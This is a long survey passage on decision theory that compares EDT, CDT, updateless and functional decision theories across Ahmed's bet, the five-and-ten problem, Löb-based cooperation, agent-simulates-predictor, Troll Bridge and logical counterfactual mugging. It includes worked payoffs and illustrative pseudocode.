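One of Gallow's examples has an ordinary predictor. Two boxes hold the same amount of money, $100 each if the predictor expected you to take the left one and $10 each if it expected you to take the right. EDT recommends taking the left box, even if you must pay up to $90 to do so. A friend who could see into both boxes would think you were wasting the money.

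In another example, you are putting stickers on two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. Santa has already packed a toy in one and a lump of coal in the other, so the stickers can't change what is inside. An oracle tells you that the present you put the reindeer sticker on will be the one with the toy. Gallow says that CDT is right to be indifferent about which present gets that sticker, even though it is tempting to put it on your own.

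An updateless agent should be indifferent too. Like the termite letter, the oracle's message is an effect of both the choice and a fact independent of it. Your policy for answering the oracle doesn't change how likely the toy is, before the message, to be in your present.

Gallow's diagnosis applies only partly to Ahmed's bet. Choosing Bet 2 does make Alice confident of P without causing P, but the test of the better-informed friend fails. A friend who sees $100 in both boxes can coherently imagine you taking either, whereas a friend who knows the whole past and the laws also knows which bet Alice will take, and cannot consistently suppose that she takes the other. The oracle cases are therefore not enough to defend CDT against Ahmed's argument.

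Gallow (2022) replies to Ahmed in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* with an account of "what would have happened" on which a different choice would have involved neither a violation of the laws nor different initial conditions. Any such account must give up something Elga assumes, because no possible world combines the same past, the same deterministic laws and a different act. One of the two proposals in Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), for example, explicitly adds impossible worlds to the standard account.

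### Weighing evidence and causes

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment revises CDT so that an agent should hold fixed every fact its decision does not affect, including the past and the laws of nature. If those facts rule out an act, there is nothing to say about how well the act would turn out. The agent should therefore evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts allow it.

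For an agent that is certain the unaffected facts determine its act, this amounts to EDT. Assuming that Bet 2 is possible is then the same as assuming that Alice takes it. For an agent certain that they leave every option open, it amounts to CDT. Otherwise the value of act A is a weighted average:

U(A) = w × (EDT value if determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT value if not determined)

Here w is the probability that the unaffected facts determine whether the agent does A, given that they leave A possible. Alice is certain of determinism, so w = 1 and she takes Bet 2.

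In Newcomb's problem, the rule favors one-boxing even when the agent thinks determination is very unlikely. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time and a 50% chance that the million is there, the EDT values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, and the CDT values are $500,000 and $501,000. If w is the weight on the EDT values, one-boxing is better when 979,000 × w > 1,000 × (1 − w), or w above about 0.001. For an agent that also thinks itself equally likely to choose either option, w reaches this threshold when the probability of determination is only about 0.2%. Kment accepts that two-boxing is not always rational, but few two-boxers can be that sure of indeterminism.

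Critics object that the recommendation of Kment's rule jumps suddenly. Suppose the agent is certain that the past gives one of its acts a 99.99% chance without determining it. The rule then recommends two boxes, by $1,000. If the agent becomes certain that the past determines the act, the rule recommends one box, by $979,000. Kment replies that the relevant beliefs jump too, because an act that was very unlikely has become impossible. That explains the jump, but it is still odd that the last hundredth of a percent should make such a large difference.

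Kment's treatment of the laws is also surprising in places. In one example, an agent must assert or deny a deterministic theory L, and knows that exactly one of these is true:

- L is true, and the past determines that the agent denies it (probability 60%).
- L is true, and the past determines that the agent asserts it (10%).
- L is false, and the agent has a one in seven chance of asserting it (30%).

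The theory is 70% likely to be true, even given that the agent asserts it. But the agent can assert L only in the last two cases, where L has probability 0.1/0.4 = 1/4, and can deny L only in the first and last cases, where L is false with probability 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. Kment therefore recommends denying a theory that the agent thinks is probably true. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it conflicts with part of the intuition that made the bet on the laws a problem for CDT.

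### What updateless rules recommend

No full analysis of these bets for updateless theories seems to have been published. In an online discussion, a developer of a proof-based form of UDT said only that the theory takes Bet 2. The analysis below is original and is derived from the theories' definitions, not from their authors' stated views.

Under updateless EDT, Alice takes Bet 2. She learns nothing about P before choosing, so her prior and updated beliefs lead to the same choice. If her policy is to take Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, while a policy of taking Bet 1 would lose her $1. As with the smoking robots, the correlation is already in the prior, so being updateless does not remove it.

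Under updateless CDT, she takes Bet 1. In Newcomb's problem, her policy can cause the forecast because it can exist before the predictor examines her. But her policy did not exist ten thousand years ago, so intervening on her policy leaves the probability of P at p, and Bet 1 is again better by $9. She would even pay to bind herself to Bet 1 in advance, so choosing from the prior does not prevent the sure loss.

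Under FDT, the answer depends on how P gets its truth value. The bet looks like this as a program:

```
def payoff(past):
    p_true = check(past)
    if agent("offer") == 1:
        return 10 if p_true else -1
    return 1 if p_true else -10
```

Suppose that `check` runs the laws forward from the past state to compute what Alice does. This calculation includes her brain running her procedure, so it contains a second call to `agent`, much as the prediction does in Newcomb's problem. If the procedure returns 2, both calls return 2 and she wins $1, whereas she loses $1 if it returns 1, so FDT recommends Bet 2.

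Now suppose that `check` only compares the past state with Bob's list. The comparison doesn't run Alice's procedure, so FDT treats the result as fixed and recommends Bet 1. The list itself doesn't depend on her procedure if it is right by luck, but it does if Bob's computer compiled it by simulating Alice from each possible past, which would make Bob a predictor.

The remaining question is whether the past state itself counts as computing her decision. Suppose someone has typed 6288 + 1048 into a calculator but not yet pressed the equals key. The calculator's state already determines that it will show 7336. If the sum had a different answer, the display would later show something else, but the same keys would have been pressed. A bet on the display therefore depends on the sum in a way that a bet on the keys does not. Ahmed's P is like a bet on the display if it concerns what the past leads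 to, and like a bet on the keys if it concerns only where the particles were.

Soares, who co-developed FDT, says in *notes on can you control the past* that cooperation with a distant twin requires more than one instance of the agent's decision algorithm. This favours treating the past state like the keys, because the world of ten thousand years ago contained the causes of Alice's algorithm but no instance of it. Someone who thinks that any process leading to a decision is part of computing it will disagree, and FDT has no agreed definition that would settle the dispute.

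An agent may be unsure whether P depends on the output of its procedure. Let c be the probability that it does, and suppose that P is otherwise fixed. Bet 2 is then worth 2c − 9(1 − c) = 11c − 9 dollars more than Bet 1, so the agent should take it only if c is above 9/11. The corresponding threshold in Newcomb's problem was 0.001, so doubts about logical dependence can decide this choice even when they would hardly matter in Newcomb's problem.

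Dai's UDT is uncertain for a different reason: its answer depends on the "mathematical intuition" that *Towards a New Decision Theory* leaves unspecified. If the accuracy of Bob's list is built into that intuition, the output "Bet 2" may imply that the past state is on the list, in which case UDT recommends Bet 2, as EDT does. If the intuition instead holds the contents of the list fixed while the output varies, UDT recommends Bet 1.

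The same reasoning extends to Elga's two problems, assuming that M is much larger than T:

| Rule | Ahmed's bet | Bet on the laws | Newcomb problem about 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updateless EDT | Bet 2 | endorse D | raise hand |
| Updateless CDT, holding the past fixed | Bet 1 | deny D | keep it down |
| FDT, if the past state counts as computing the decision | Bet 2 | endorse D | raise hand |
| FDT, if it does not | Bet 1 | endorse D | keep it down |

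The last row contains the pair of answers that Elga proved no suppositional theory can give. FDT can give them because neither the past nor the laws of nature are outputs of Alice's procedure, so it holds both fixed while varying her act. No possible world combines that past and those laws with a different act. FDT therefore avoids Elga's proof much as Williamson and Sandgren's use of impossible worlds does, and its answer is incomplete without an account of logical counterfactuals.

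## The five-and-ten problem and the agent that can simulate its predictor

Most of the recommendations so far depend on how a forecast, or another agent's choice, would vary with the agent's own choice. The stories include this information, but a real agent would have to work it out. The best-developed method, which uses formal proofs, gives the intended answer in Newcomb's problem but can fail in a simple choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

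### Choosing by proof

In proof-based UDT, the agent has its own source code, the world's source code, and a formal system for proving things about both. The usual system is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express facts about what programs return. Slepnev's agent of 2010 searched for proofs up to a fixed length. Soares and Fallenstein define a version with no limit, which goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst:

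```
def udt():
    for outcome in outcomes:        # best first
        for action in actions:
            if provable("if I return action, world() returns outcome"):
                return action
    return actions[0]
```

In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds no proof that either action yields $1,001,000. It then finds a proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and takes one box.

As in Slepnev's earlier version, the search also covers any copy that provably gives the same answers as the agent. An FDT agent that relies on a graph needs someone to identify the copies before it can draw the arrows.

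The drawback is that `provable` must determine whether a proof of any length exists, which no computer can do in general. It requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not write a practical program. They are more worried that the best policy may have no provable outcome, as in a world that involves chance or one where other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

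Another difficulty is that the "if" in these proofs is material implication, so an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. Since the agent will take only one action, every statement about what the other actions would lead to is vacuously true, and the agent may be able to prove some of the absurd ones.

### How the agent comes to take $5

*Embedded Agency* illustrates the danger with an agent that can take $5 or $10 and wants only money. The two programs are roughly these:

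```
agent():
    search for a long time for a proof that
        taking 5 yields x and taking 10 yields y, with x > y
    if the search succeeds, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

world():
    return agent()
```

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5, even though $10 is more and taking $10 is the default.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove this conditional only for statements it can already prove. This is surprising because the conditional seems to express only a modest trust in proofs, which the system should be able to affirm for any statement.

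Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0". The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find it. P rates $5 above $10, so the agent takes $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes $5 and the world returns 5.
4. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take $10 and an implication with a false premise is true.
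5. So if P has a proof, P is true.
6. The formal system can go through steps 1 to 5 itself, because it has both programs. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, and the agent forms no false beliefs. The agent takes $5 because it has proved that taking $10 would get it nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes $5. Further thought does not help, because a long search allows the agent to find the proof.

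The example relies on $10 being the default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that accepts any proofs about its two options and looks at short ones first. It takes $10, because the straightforward proofs are very short when the world simply returns whatever the agent returns. If we replace the world with a program that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the straightforward proofs get longer. The spurious proof hardly changes, because it doesn't involve working out what the world would do with an agent that took $10.

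In *UDT with known search order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) works out exactly when the search order causes trouble. The agent has a halting oracle. For each bill, it tests possible payoffs one at a time and records the first for which a proof exists, then takes the bill with the larger recorded payoff. Suppose it tests $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill. If it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields $0. It would then record $0 for the $10 bill and take the $5. A proof that it won't take the $10 would therefore make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

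Benson-Tilsen's general rule implies that, if ties go to the $10 bill, the agent takes the $5 bill exactly when the first payoff it tests for the $10 bill is below both $5 and the first payoff it tests for the $5 bill. An agent that first tests $7 for the $10 bill therefore takes the $10 bill, although $7 is also the wrong payoff. The agent is vulnerable because it knows its own search order, which lets it infer what it would record if a given proof existed.

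People don't have this problem. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 may think that she would take the $5 only if she had gone blind. This belief is odd but harmless, because it makes the worse option look bad. The formal agent's odd belief makes the better option look bad, so the agent never takes that option and never finds out what it would get.

### Playing chicken, and other repairs

Vladimir Nesov proposed the best-known repair, which appears in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011). The agent first checks whether its formal system proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action immediately. Otherwise, it looks for a proof of each action's payoff and picks the action with the highest proven payoff. Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe".

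If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, the agent never has to carry out this threat, because doing so would make a proved statement false. The rule therefore guarantees that the system cannot prove that the agent will refuse the $10, and the spurious argument needs such a proof.

The same reasoning shows that the agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem. From the world program, the system proves that one-boxing yields $1,000,000. Suppose it also proved that one-boxing yields $42. Since the world cannot return both amounts, the system would have proved that the agent does not one-box. But the agent takes any action that the system proves it does not take, so it would one-box, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore proves only one payoff for each action, and the agent compares $1,000,000 with $1,000.

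The agents in Benson-Tilsen's paper are guaranteed the best result only if they test the highest conceivable payoff first for every action. With that search order, an agent that could prove it wouldn't take some action would record the highest payoff for that action, and so would favor the kind of action it had ruled out. Soares and Fallenstein's program has this protection because it starts with the best outcome.

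Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unattractive because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its code would keep the rule. For an agent that works with probabilities instead of proofs, the obvious equivalent is to take any action it gives a probability of zero, but in one framework this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal. Slepnev's agent also gives up if it cannot prove a payoff for every action, which he expects to happen in games between players with different payoffs.

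The rule also does not explain what a logical counterfactual is. Soares and Fallenstein apply their method to a program that always returns "Low", in a world where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. Because the program provably never returns Medium, there is a proof that returning Medium would yield 3, and the method may recommend Medium. The protection works only when the agent is reasoning about itself, so it does not help the agent judge what another program should have done.

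A reader of Slepnev's post suggested discarding an implication if the shortest way to prove it is to refute its premise. Slepnev replied that he could adjust the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so whether the test worked would depend on details unrelated to the decision.

*Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* gives another repair, which needs no oracle. The agent searches for a limited time for guarantees of the form "if I do this, I get at least u", and acts on the largest. In the five-and-ten problem, a guarantee of at least $0 for the $10 bill does no harm if the agent also finds a guarantee of at least $10. It cannot find a guarantee of more than $10 for the $5 bill, because it would act on that guarantee and receive only $5, making the guarantee false. It therefore takes the $10 if it has time to prove that doing so yields at least $10.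 How much time it needs depends on the world, and Slepnev had complained that such a limit is a "magic constant" that the world program does not supply.

Real agents are never quite sure what they will do, but Demski and Garrabrant show that this uncertainty often does not solve the problem. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the spurious argument for the case where it does. If its only doubt is that a cosmic ray might damage its circuits, then imagining the other action means imagining being damaged, as in Soares's example of the $1 and the $100.

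A stronger measure is to make the agent occasionally act at random, at moments it cannot foresee. It then sometimes takes the $10 and learns that doing so yields $10. This works when nothing depends on a prediction of the agent's action, but a random act shows only what happens when the act is unexpected. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft, but would reject an applicant who planned to steal. Similarly, if an agent normally takes both of Newcomb's boxes and the predictor cannot foresee its random acts, the agent will find the opaque box empty whenever it one-boxes at random, and would learn that one-boxing pays nothing.

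Schwarz asks why FDT requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses A, which is an ordinary possibility even if it isn't true. This avoids the contradiction for an agent that doesn't know what kind of agent it is. An agent that has its own source code can rule out this supposition too, unless it sets that knowledge aside, and then it needs a rule for what else to set aside.

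### Cooperation through Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem can also help the agent. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent will cooperate with it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If P has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof, so both cooperate. The five-and-ten problem also involves a statement that is true if it is provable, but the outcome here is better. Provided that Peano Arithmetic proves only truths about these programs, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects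 against it.

A program that cooperated only with exact copies of itself would not cooperate with its own code in a different format. FairBot can cooperate with programs that are not copies of it, because its choice depends on what it can prove about the opponent's behavior. Proofs can therefore establish a logical dependence between different programs that behave in related ways.

The original FairBot also searches for proofs without limit. Andrew Critch described a version that stops at proofs of length k, and two of these cooperate if k is large enough. How large k must be is one of the open problems on Levine's list. Such limits matter a lot when one agent can compute more than the other.

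### A weak predictor and a strong agent

Gary Drescher, who devised the puzzle about the digit of pi, also devised one called agent simulates predictor. According to *All of Gary_Drescher's Comments + Replies*, he distilled it from prisoner's dilemmas that Dai and others had been discussing. It is a Newcomb problem in which the predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent, so it reasons about the agent in general terms. The agent has enough computing power to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation before choosing.

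If the agent simulates its predictor and learns whether the opaque box is full, it treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, since doing so adds $1,000. The predictor can foresee this without running a simulation, by reasoning that the agent will calculate the forecast, treat it as settled, and take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only $1,000. An agent without the computing power to simulate the predictor could have taken one box and received $1 million.

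*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) proves versions of this for agents that look for the best payoff first. It uses Peano Arithmetic and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano Arithmetic is sound. The two sides differ in their axioms and in how long they can search:

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | What happens |
|---|---|---|
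| all proofs in Peano Arithmetic | ZFC proofs up to length N | The agent takes one box and gets $1,000,000 |
| ZFC proofs up to length N | all proofs in Peano Arithmetic | The agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent cannot run the predictor's unlimited search, but its axioms imply that the predictor's proofs are reliable and that Peano Arithmetic can prove the result of the agent's own finite calculation. The agent can therefore prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the agent one-boxes, and that one-boxing yields $1,000,000.

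In the second row, the predictor's search is finite, so the agent can trace it and prove what the predictor forecasts. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, so it takes both. If the forecast is two-boxing, the best payoff it can prove is $1,000, from taking both, so it takes both again. The predictor can quickly prove that the agent two-boxes in either case, so it leaves the box empty.

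The agent in the second row cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, let alone that its forecasts are right. A commenter on the post suggested that two-boxing may therefore be correct. The commenter was also troubled that the agent proves one-boxing yields nothing but does not prove it yields a million. A good method would presumably treat the two statements alike.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game from Slepnev in which the better predictor also loses. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so he writes 9 and trusts it to adapt. The agent simulates him, sees the 9, and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The human wins $9 because he could not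 see what the agent would write.

Another forum member objected to Drescher that the weak predictor is in effect a rock, since its output doesn't depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that there was no dependence under UDT's definition at the time, but replied that the puzzle is about whether that definition is right, so the definition can't settle it.

His reply seems right, since a UDT agent leaves the $1,000 even after seeing that the transparent box is full. In Drescher's puzzle, the agent learns the contents by calculating instead of looking. Proof-based UDT starts from everything it can prove, so it has in effect looked inside the box before it compares its options.

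### Choosing a policy after a little thought

To avoid this, an agent needs a starting point where it has not yet worked everything out. It must then assign probabilities to statements it has neither proved nor refuted.

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. Levine explains that it works like a market in these statements, where a statement's price on a given day is its probability on that day. A slow theorem prover keeps producing new results. The defining condition is that no trader who computes reasonably fast (in polynomial time) and risks a bounded amount can make unlimited profits. A claim about what a program returns therefore has a sensible price before anyone has finished running the program, at least once the market has run long enough.

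This fills part of the gap that Dai left in 2009, when he assumed a "mathematical intuition" about unproved facts. But it provides no way to evaluate an act that the agent is almost certain not to perform. When the prices of "I take the $10 and get nothing" and "I take the $10" are both close to zero, their ratio can be badly wrong, and an agent that never takes the $10 never corrects the mistake.

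*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) combines logical induction with updateless choice. The agent runs the market for a short time and uses those early prices to choose a policy. It then runs the market much longer and follows the policy to act on the later prices, which serve the same role as observations in ordinary UDT. If the full run lasts n rounds, the early stage might last log n rounds, which is about 14 when n is a million.

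In the five-and-ten problem, the agent occasionally tries random policies, so it eventually learns that taking $10 yields $10. In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, suppose the predictor thinks for longer than the agent's early stage but for less time than the agent's full run. The agent chooses its policy before it knows the prediction, and the predictor has time to work out that policy and respond to it. The early prices therefore show that one-boxing is correlated with a full box, and the agent adopts one-boxing as its policy. It keeps to this policy even when it can later calculate that the box is full.

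The best policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it puts in the million whenever one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and average about $1,000,050. If it puts in a share of the million equal to the probability that the agent will one-box, the best policy is always to one-box.

These results hold only in the limit, for agents that have run long enough. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it depends entirely on the length of the early stage. Even so, it handles the problem for the right reason, since the agent chooses while the forecast can still depend on its choice.

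Drescher had already asked whether any method that stops early could work in a harder version of his puzzle, where the agent gets no money unless its answer includes a full simulation of the predictor. His correspondent replied that the agent could settle on one-boxing first and then complete the simulation, so the predictor would only need to follow the agent up to that decision. Drescher's other version encrypts the rules of the game and makes the simulation the key to reading them, so the agent must simulate the predictor before it knows what it is choosing. The agent might try not to use what it has learned, but the correspondent had no good answer for how an algorithm would decide which conclusions to ignore.

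### The troll under the bridge

Policy selection fails in a case called Troll Bridge, which Demski attributes mainly to a colleague. An agent can stay and get 5, or cross a bridge and get 10. A troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because of random exploration, and the agent then gets 0. The agent should obviously cross on purpose.

Suppose, however, that by the end of its early stage the agent has a proof that crossing yields 0. It will then choose a policy of not crossing. If it crosses anyway, it must be exploring, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing yields 0, crossing yields 0. By Löb's theorem there is such a proof, so the agent crosses only at random. Each random crossing ends in an explosion, which seems to confirm that crossing is a bad idea.

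A shorter early stage only delays this, because the stage will eventually include the proof as long as it keeps growing with the agent's computing time. The argument is a sketch that Demski says he had not checked in detail, and the researcher Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth strongly favoured crossing. Demski thought the trader would go bankrupt as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing was bad.

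The troll is also an unfair opponent by the standard of the earlier theorems about self-modification, because it responds to the agent's reason for crossing. Failing against it is therefore weaker evidence that an agent chooses badly. The case is still a serious problem for the proposed way of learning counterfactuals, because exploration was meant to correct the agent's false belief and instead reinforces it.

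### When to stop thinking

An agent that chooses its policy too early relies on prices that are still close to noise, but one that waits too long may already know the forecast and have lost the benefit of choosing from the prior. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* ends by asking whether anything principled can be said about the best time to choose.

One of Demski's examples shows why this point matters. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the creator can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting but would rather plant than never be run. If it chooses its policy before working out whether it exists, it chooses to plant. If its axioms include facts from which it can infer that it exists, it sees no reason to plant. The length of the early stage then makes no difference, because the agent had the damaging information from the start. The homeowner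 who converted to UDT after opening the letter had the same problem.

Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent look for muggings and weak predictors at the start and commit itself as soon as it detects one. Demski answered that the agent's earliest beliefs would be too poor for it to recognise such situations. Richard Ngo asked whether a still earlier stage could decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but leave the first choice to an even more ignorant agent. Soto thinks there is no general solution, because an agent could know which facts to ignore only if it had already thought about them or happened to start with the right prior.

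Soto argues convincingly against a single rule for all possible worlds, but there could still be rules that work well in worlds like ours. Demski hopes to find some by studying which facts people think it is reasonable to be updateless about. He thinks an AI system that is too updateless might give influence to beings that we don't believe exist, while one that is not updateless enough could miss opportunities to cooperate.

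Someone who describes a decision problem from outside can plug in different agents and see what each would get. Demski argues that an agent inside the problem cannot do this, but can partly recover that view by reasoning from an early stage at which its own choice was still open. Different stages give different answers about what depends on the choice, and nothing singles one out as correct. If that is right, logical counterfactuals, which ask what would happen if a fixed computation gave another output, have no single answer, and it is a mistake to search for one true graph of logical dependence. Proof-based methods give definite answers, but those answers can lead an agent to take the $5 bill when it could have taken the $10.

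### Dai's open problems and people without source code

Dai now thinks that UDT has made decision theory harder. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he writes that the field used to have one major open problem, the dispute between CDT and EDT over Newcomb's problem, and now has many. He isn't sure that UDT is on the right track. As far as he knows, nobody has definitively solved any of the problems he lists, and most are wide open.

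The list includes the problem of how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals so that they lead to reasonable decisions. It also includes "commitment races", in which each agent gains by committing itself before it has thought about what the others will do. The human who wrote 9 won a race of this kind. Who moves first depends on who reasons about whom, not on who acts earlier in time, and Dai says it is unclear how to make an agent updateless about its own reasoning.

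Three of the problems concern groups of agents or copies. First, UDT assumes that an agent cares about how the whole world goes, but people seem to care specifically about themselves, and such self-centred values are unstable in an agent that can modify itself. Second, UDT turns questions about how to reason when one might have many copies into questions about preference, and Dai asks where those preferences would come from. Third, game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. Demski similarly argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that UDT lacks the concepts to handle coordination between agents, and he connects this with UDT's difficulties with logical uncertainty.

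Dai gives a separate example in which CDT agents earn more than UDT agents. Most agents in a population follow UDT, a few follow CDT, and nobody can tell which are which. Random pairs play a single prisoner's dilemma. With the earlier payoffs and 1% of agents following CDT, UDT agents cooperate, because most of their partners reason as they do, and they average $990,000. CDT agents defect and average $991,000. As long as UDT agents keep cooperating, the $1,000 advantage is the same whatever the proportions, but everyone's average payoff falls as CDT agents become more common.

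The remaining problem on the list is how people can apply the theory to their own decisions. UDT assumes that the agent has its source code and inputs as strings of symbols. Whether its decision is correlated with another agent's is then a well-defined, though hard, mathematical question. People have no such code to examine. Dai asks how they should judge these correlations, and he knows of no definitive answer.

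A person can use ordinary evidence, such as a predictor's record or a resemblance between two people's reasoning. But as the bowling scores showed, a person can't tell from a good record whether the forecasts track anyone's reasoning. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent has full control over its exact copies and sharply less over agents that merely resemble it, but gives no formula for how much less. Soares and Fallenstein show that measuring this is difficult even with source code. They can model an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time as the agent's algorithm plus some randomness, but they have no comparable model for an opponent whose reasoning resembles the agent's without referring to it.

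How much this matters depends on the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, a rough judgement is enough because one-boxing needs only a 0.001 probability of dependence. In Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the other player's choice follows a player's reasoning, she gains 1 by cooperating. If it is independent, she loses 1, so she should cooperate only if she thinks dependence is more likely than independence. Nobody knows how to calculate that probability for two people who have merely read the same books and thought about them in similar ways.

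## Counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin

An agent that settles its policy early has to assign probabilities to mathematical facts it has not yet worked out. In counterfactual mugging, these probabilities can determine whether the agent pays. In the original problem, Omega tosses a coin, and UDT pays because its prior still gives the side that did not come up a probability of one half. The mathematical version replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega announces that the 10,000th decimal digit is even and asks for $100. Had the digit been odd, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid on hearing "even". The agent can calculate that the digit is 8.

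### One digit, two priors

The program for this problem is the same as for the mugging with a coin, except that "even" replaces "heads" and the sums are larger. Suppose the prior gives each parity of the digit a probability of one half. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. It still pays after calculating the digit, because the calculation does not change the prior.

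If the prior contains the digit, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, so UDT refuses. Between these extremes, UDT pays unless its prior probability that the digit is even exceeds 100/101, or about 99%.

The calculation does not depend on whether the outcome could have been different, although many people would pay for a coin but not for a digit because the coin could have landed the other way and the digit could not. The distinction is also less clear than it seems. Suppose that Omega picks the position of the digit at random and, if the digit is odd, considers what the agent would have done at a position with an even one. An agent that decides using a prior that contains every digit of pi would then pay, because about half the positions hold odd digits and the agent does not know in advance which position Omega will pick.

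With a fixed position, somebody has to say what Omega imagines when the digit is odd. A reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a forum post about this problem, objected that the question has no answer. An agent that checked an odd digit would find it odd, so there is no fact about what it would do after verifying that it is even. The program avoids the difficulty, since Omega only runs the agent on the message "even". But Omega could instead imagine the agent as it would have been in a world where the digit was even, with a prior to match. For agents whose prior contains the true digit, the two methods give very different results:

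| Agent's prior | Digit even | Digit odd | Average over many digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Contains the digit; Omega changes only the message | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Contains the digit; Omega changes the prior too | $0 | $0 | $0 |

In the middle row, an agent that knows the digit is odd expects never to hear "even", so it expects a policy of paying on "even" to cost nothing. In the last row, Omega imagines an agent that knows the digit is even, and that agent refuses to pay. Mathematical knowledge in the prior is therefore harmless, or even useful, unless the predictor imagines the agent without that knowledge.

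Another suggestion under the same post was that Omega look for proofs of "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and believe the statement with the shorter proof. This works if the digit is much harder to compute than the agent is to analyse. If the parity has a very short proof, the agent may lose the prize through no fault of its own. One reply was that a fact so easy to prove makes a poor coin, because no earlier version of the agent would have been unsure of it.

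The agent can have a similar problem. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* worked through a formal version in which an agent limited to short proofs makes the choice that earns the reward, but only because it cannot figure out what would happen if it chose otherwise.

### Writing a successor that can do the sum

The main argument for paying starts with an AI that cannot compute the digit but must write a program that will face Omega with ample computing power. The AI decides only whether the program should pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that accepts bets on digits of pi at all should accept this one, so it writes a program that pays. The program will pay even though, by the time Omega asks, it may find the parity as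 obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

If an agent should always do what it would have committed to, it seems to need a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it keeps using even after proving or refuting them. The post describes this as startling, because the agent would make sacrifices for the sake of worlds it knows are impossible.

*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) suggests that the agent inherit this prior from its creators, who were too weak to do the calculation. But the agent cannot ignore what it calculates. Suppose someone offers it an ordinary bet that wins $110 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. If the prior treats odd and even as equally likely, accepting without calculating gains $5 on average, while calculating first and accepting only if the digit is odd gains $55. The workshop's solution, which borrows an idea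 from Dai, is for the agent to choose which program to run next instead of which act to perform. The best program for the bet calculates the digit and then decides, while the best program for the mugging pays regardless of the digit.

To define a probability distribution over mathematical falsehoods, the workshop first tried to build theories one axiom at a time, rejecting any with a short proof of a contradiction. This method can get stuck, because a statement and its negation may both lead to a short contradiction. The version that worked starts from theories such as "Peano Arithmetic, and the digit is even" and "Peano Arithmetic, and the digit is odd", one of which must be inconsistent. It draws valid proofs at random from each, favouring short ones, and counts how often a proof that starts from a given act ends in a given payoff. An inconsistent theory can still give usable answers if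 its contradiction takes a long proof to reach. Somebody still has to choose how much weight each theory gets.

### Correlations that exist only in the prior

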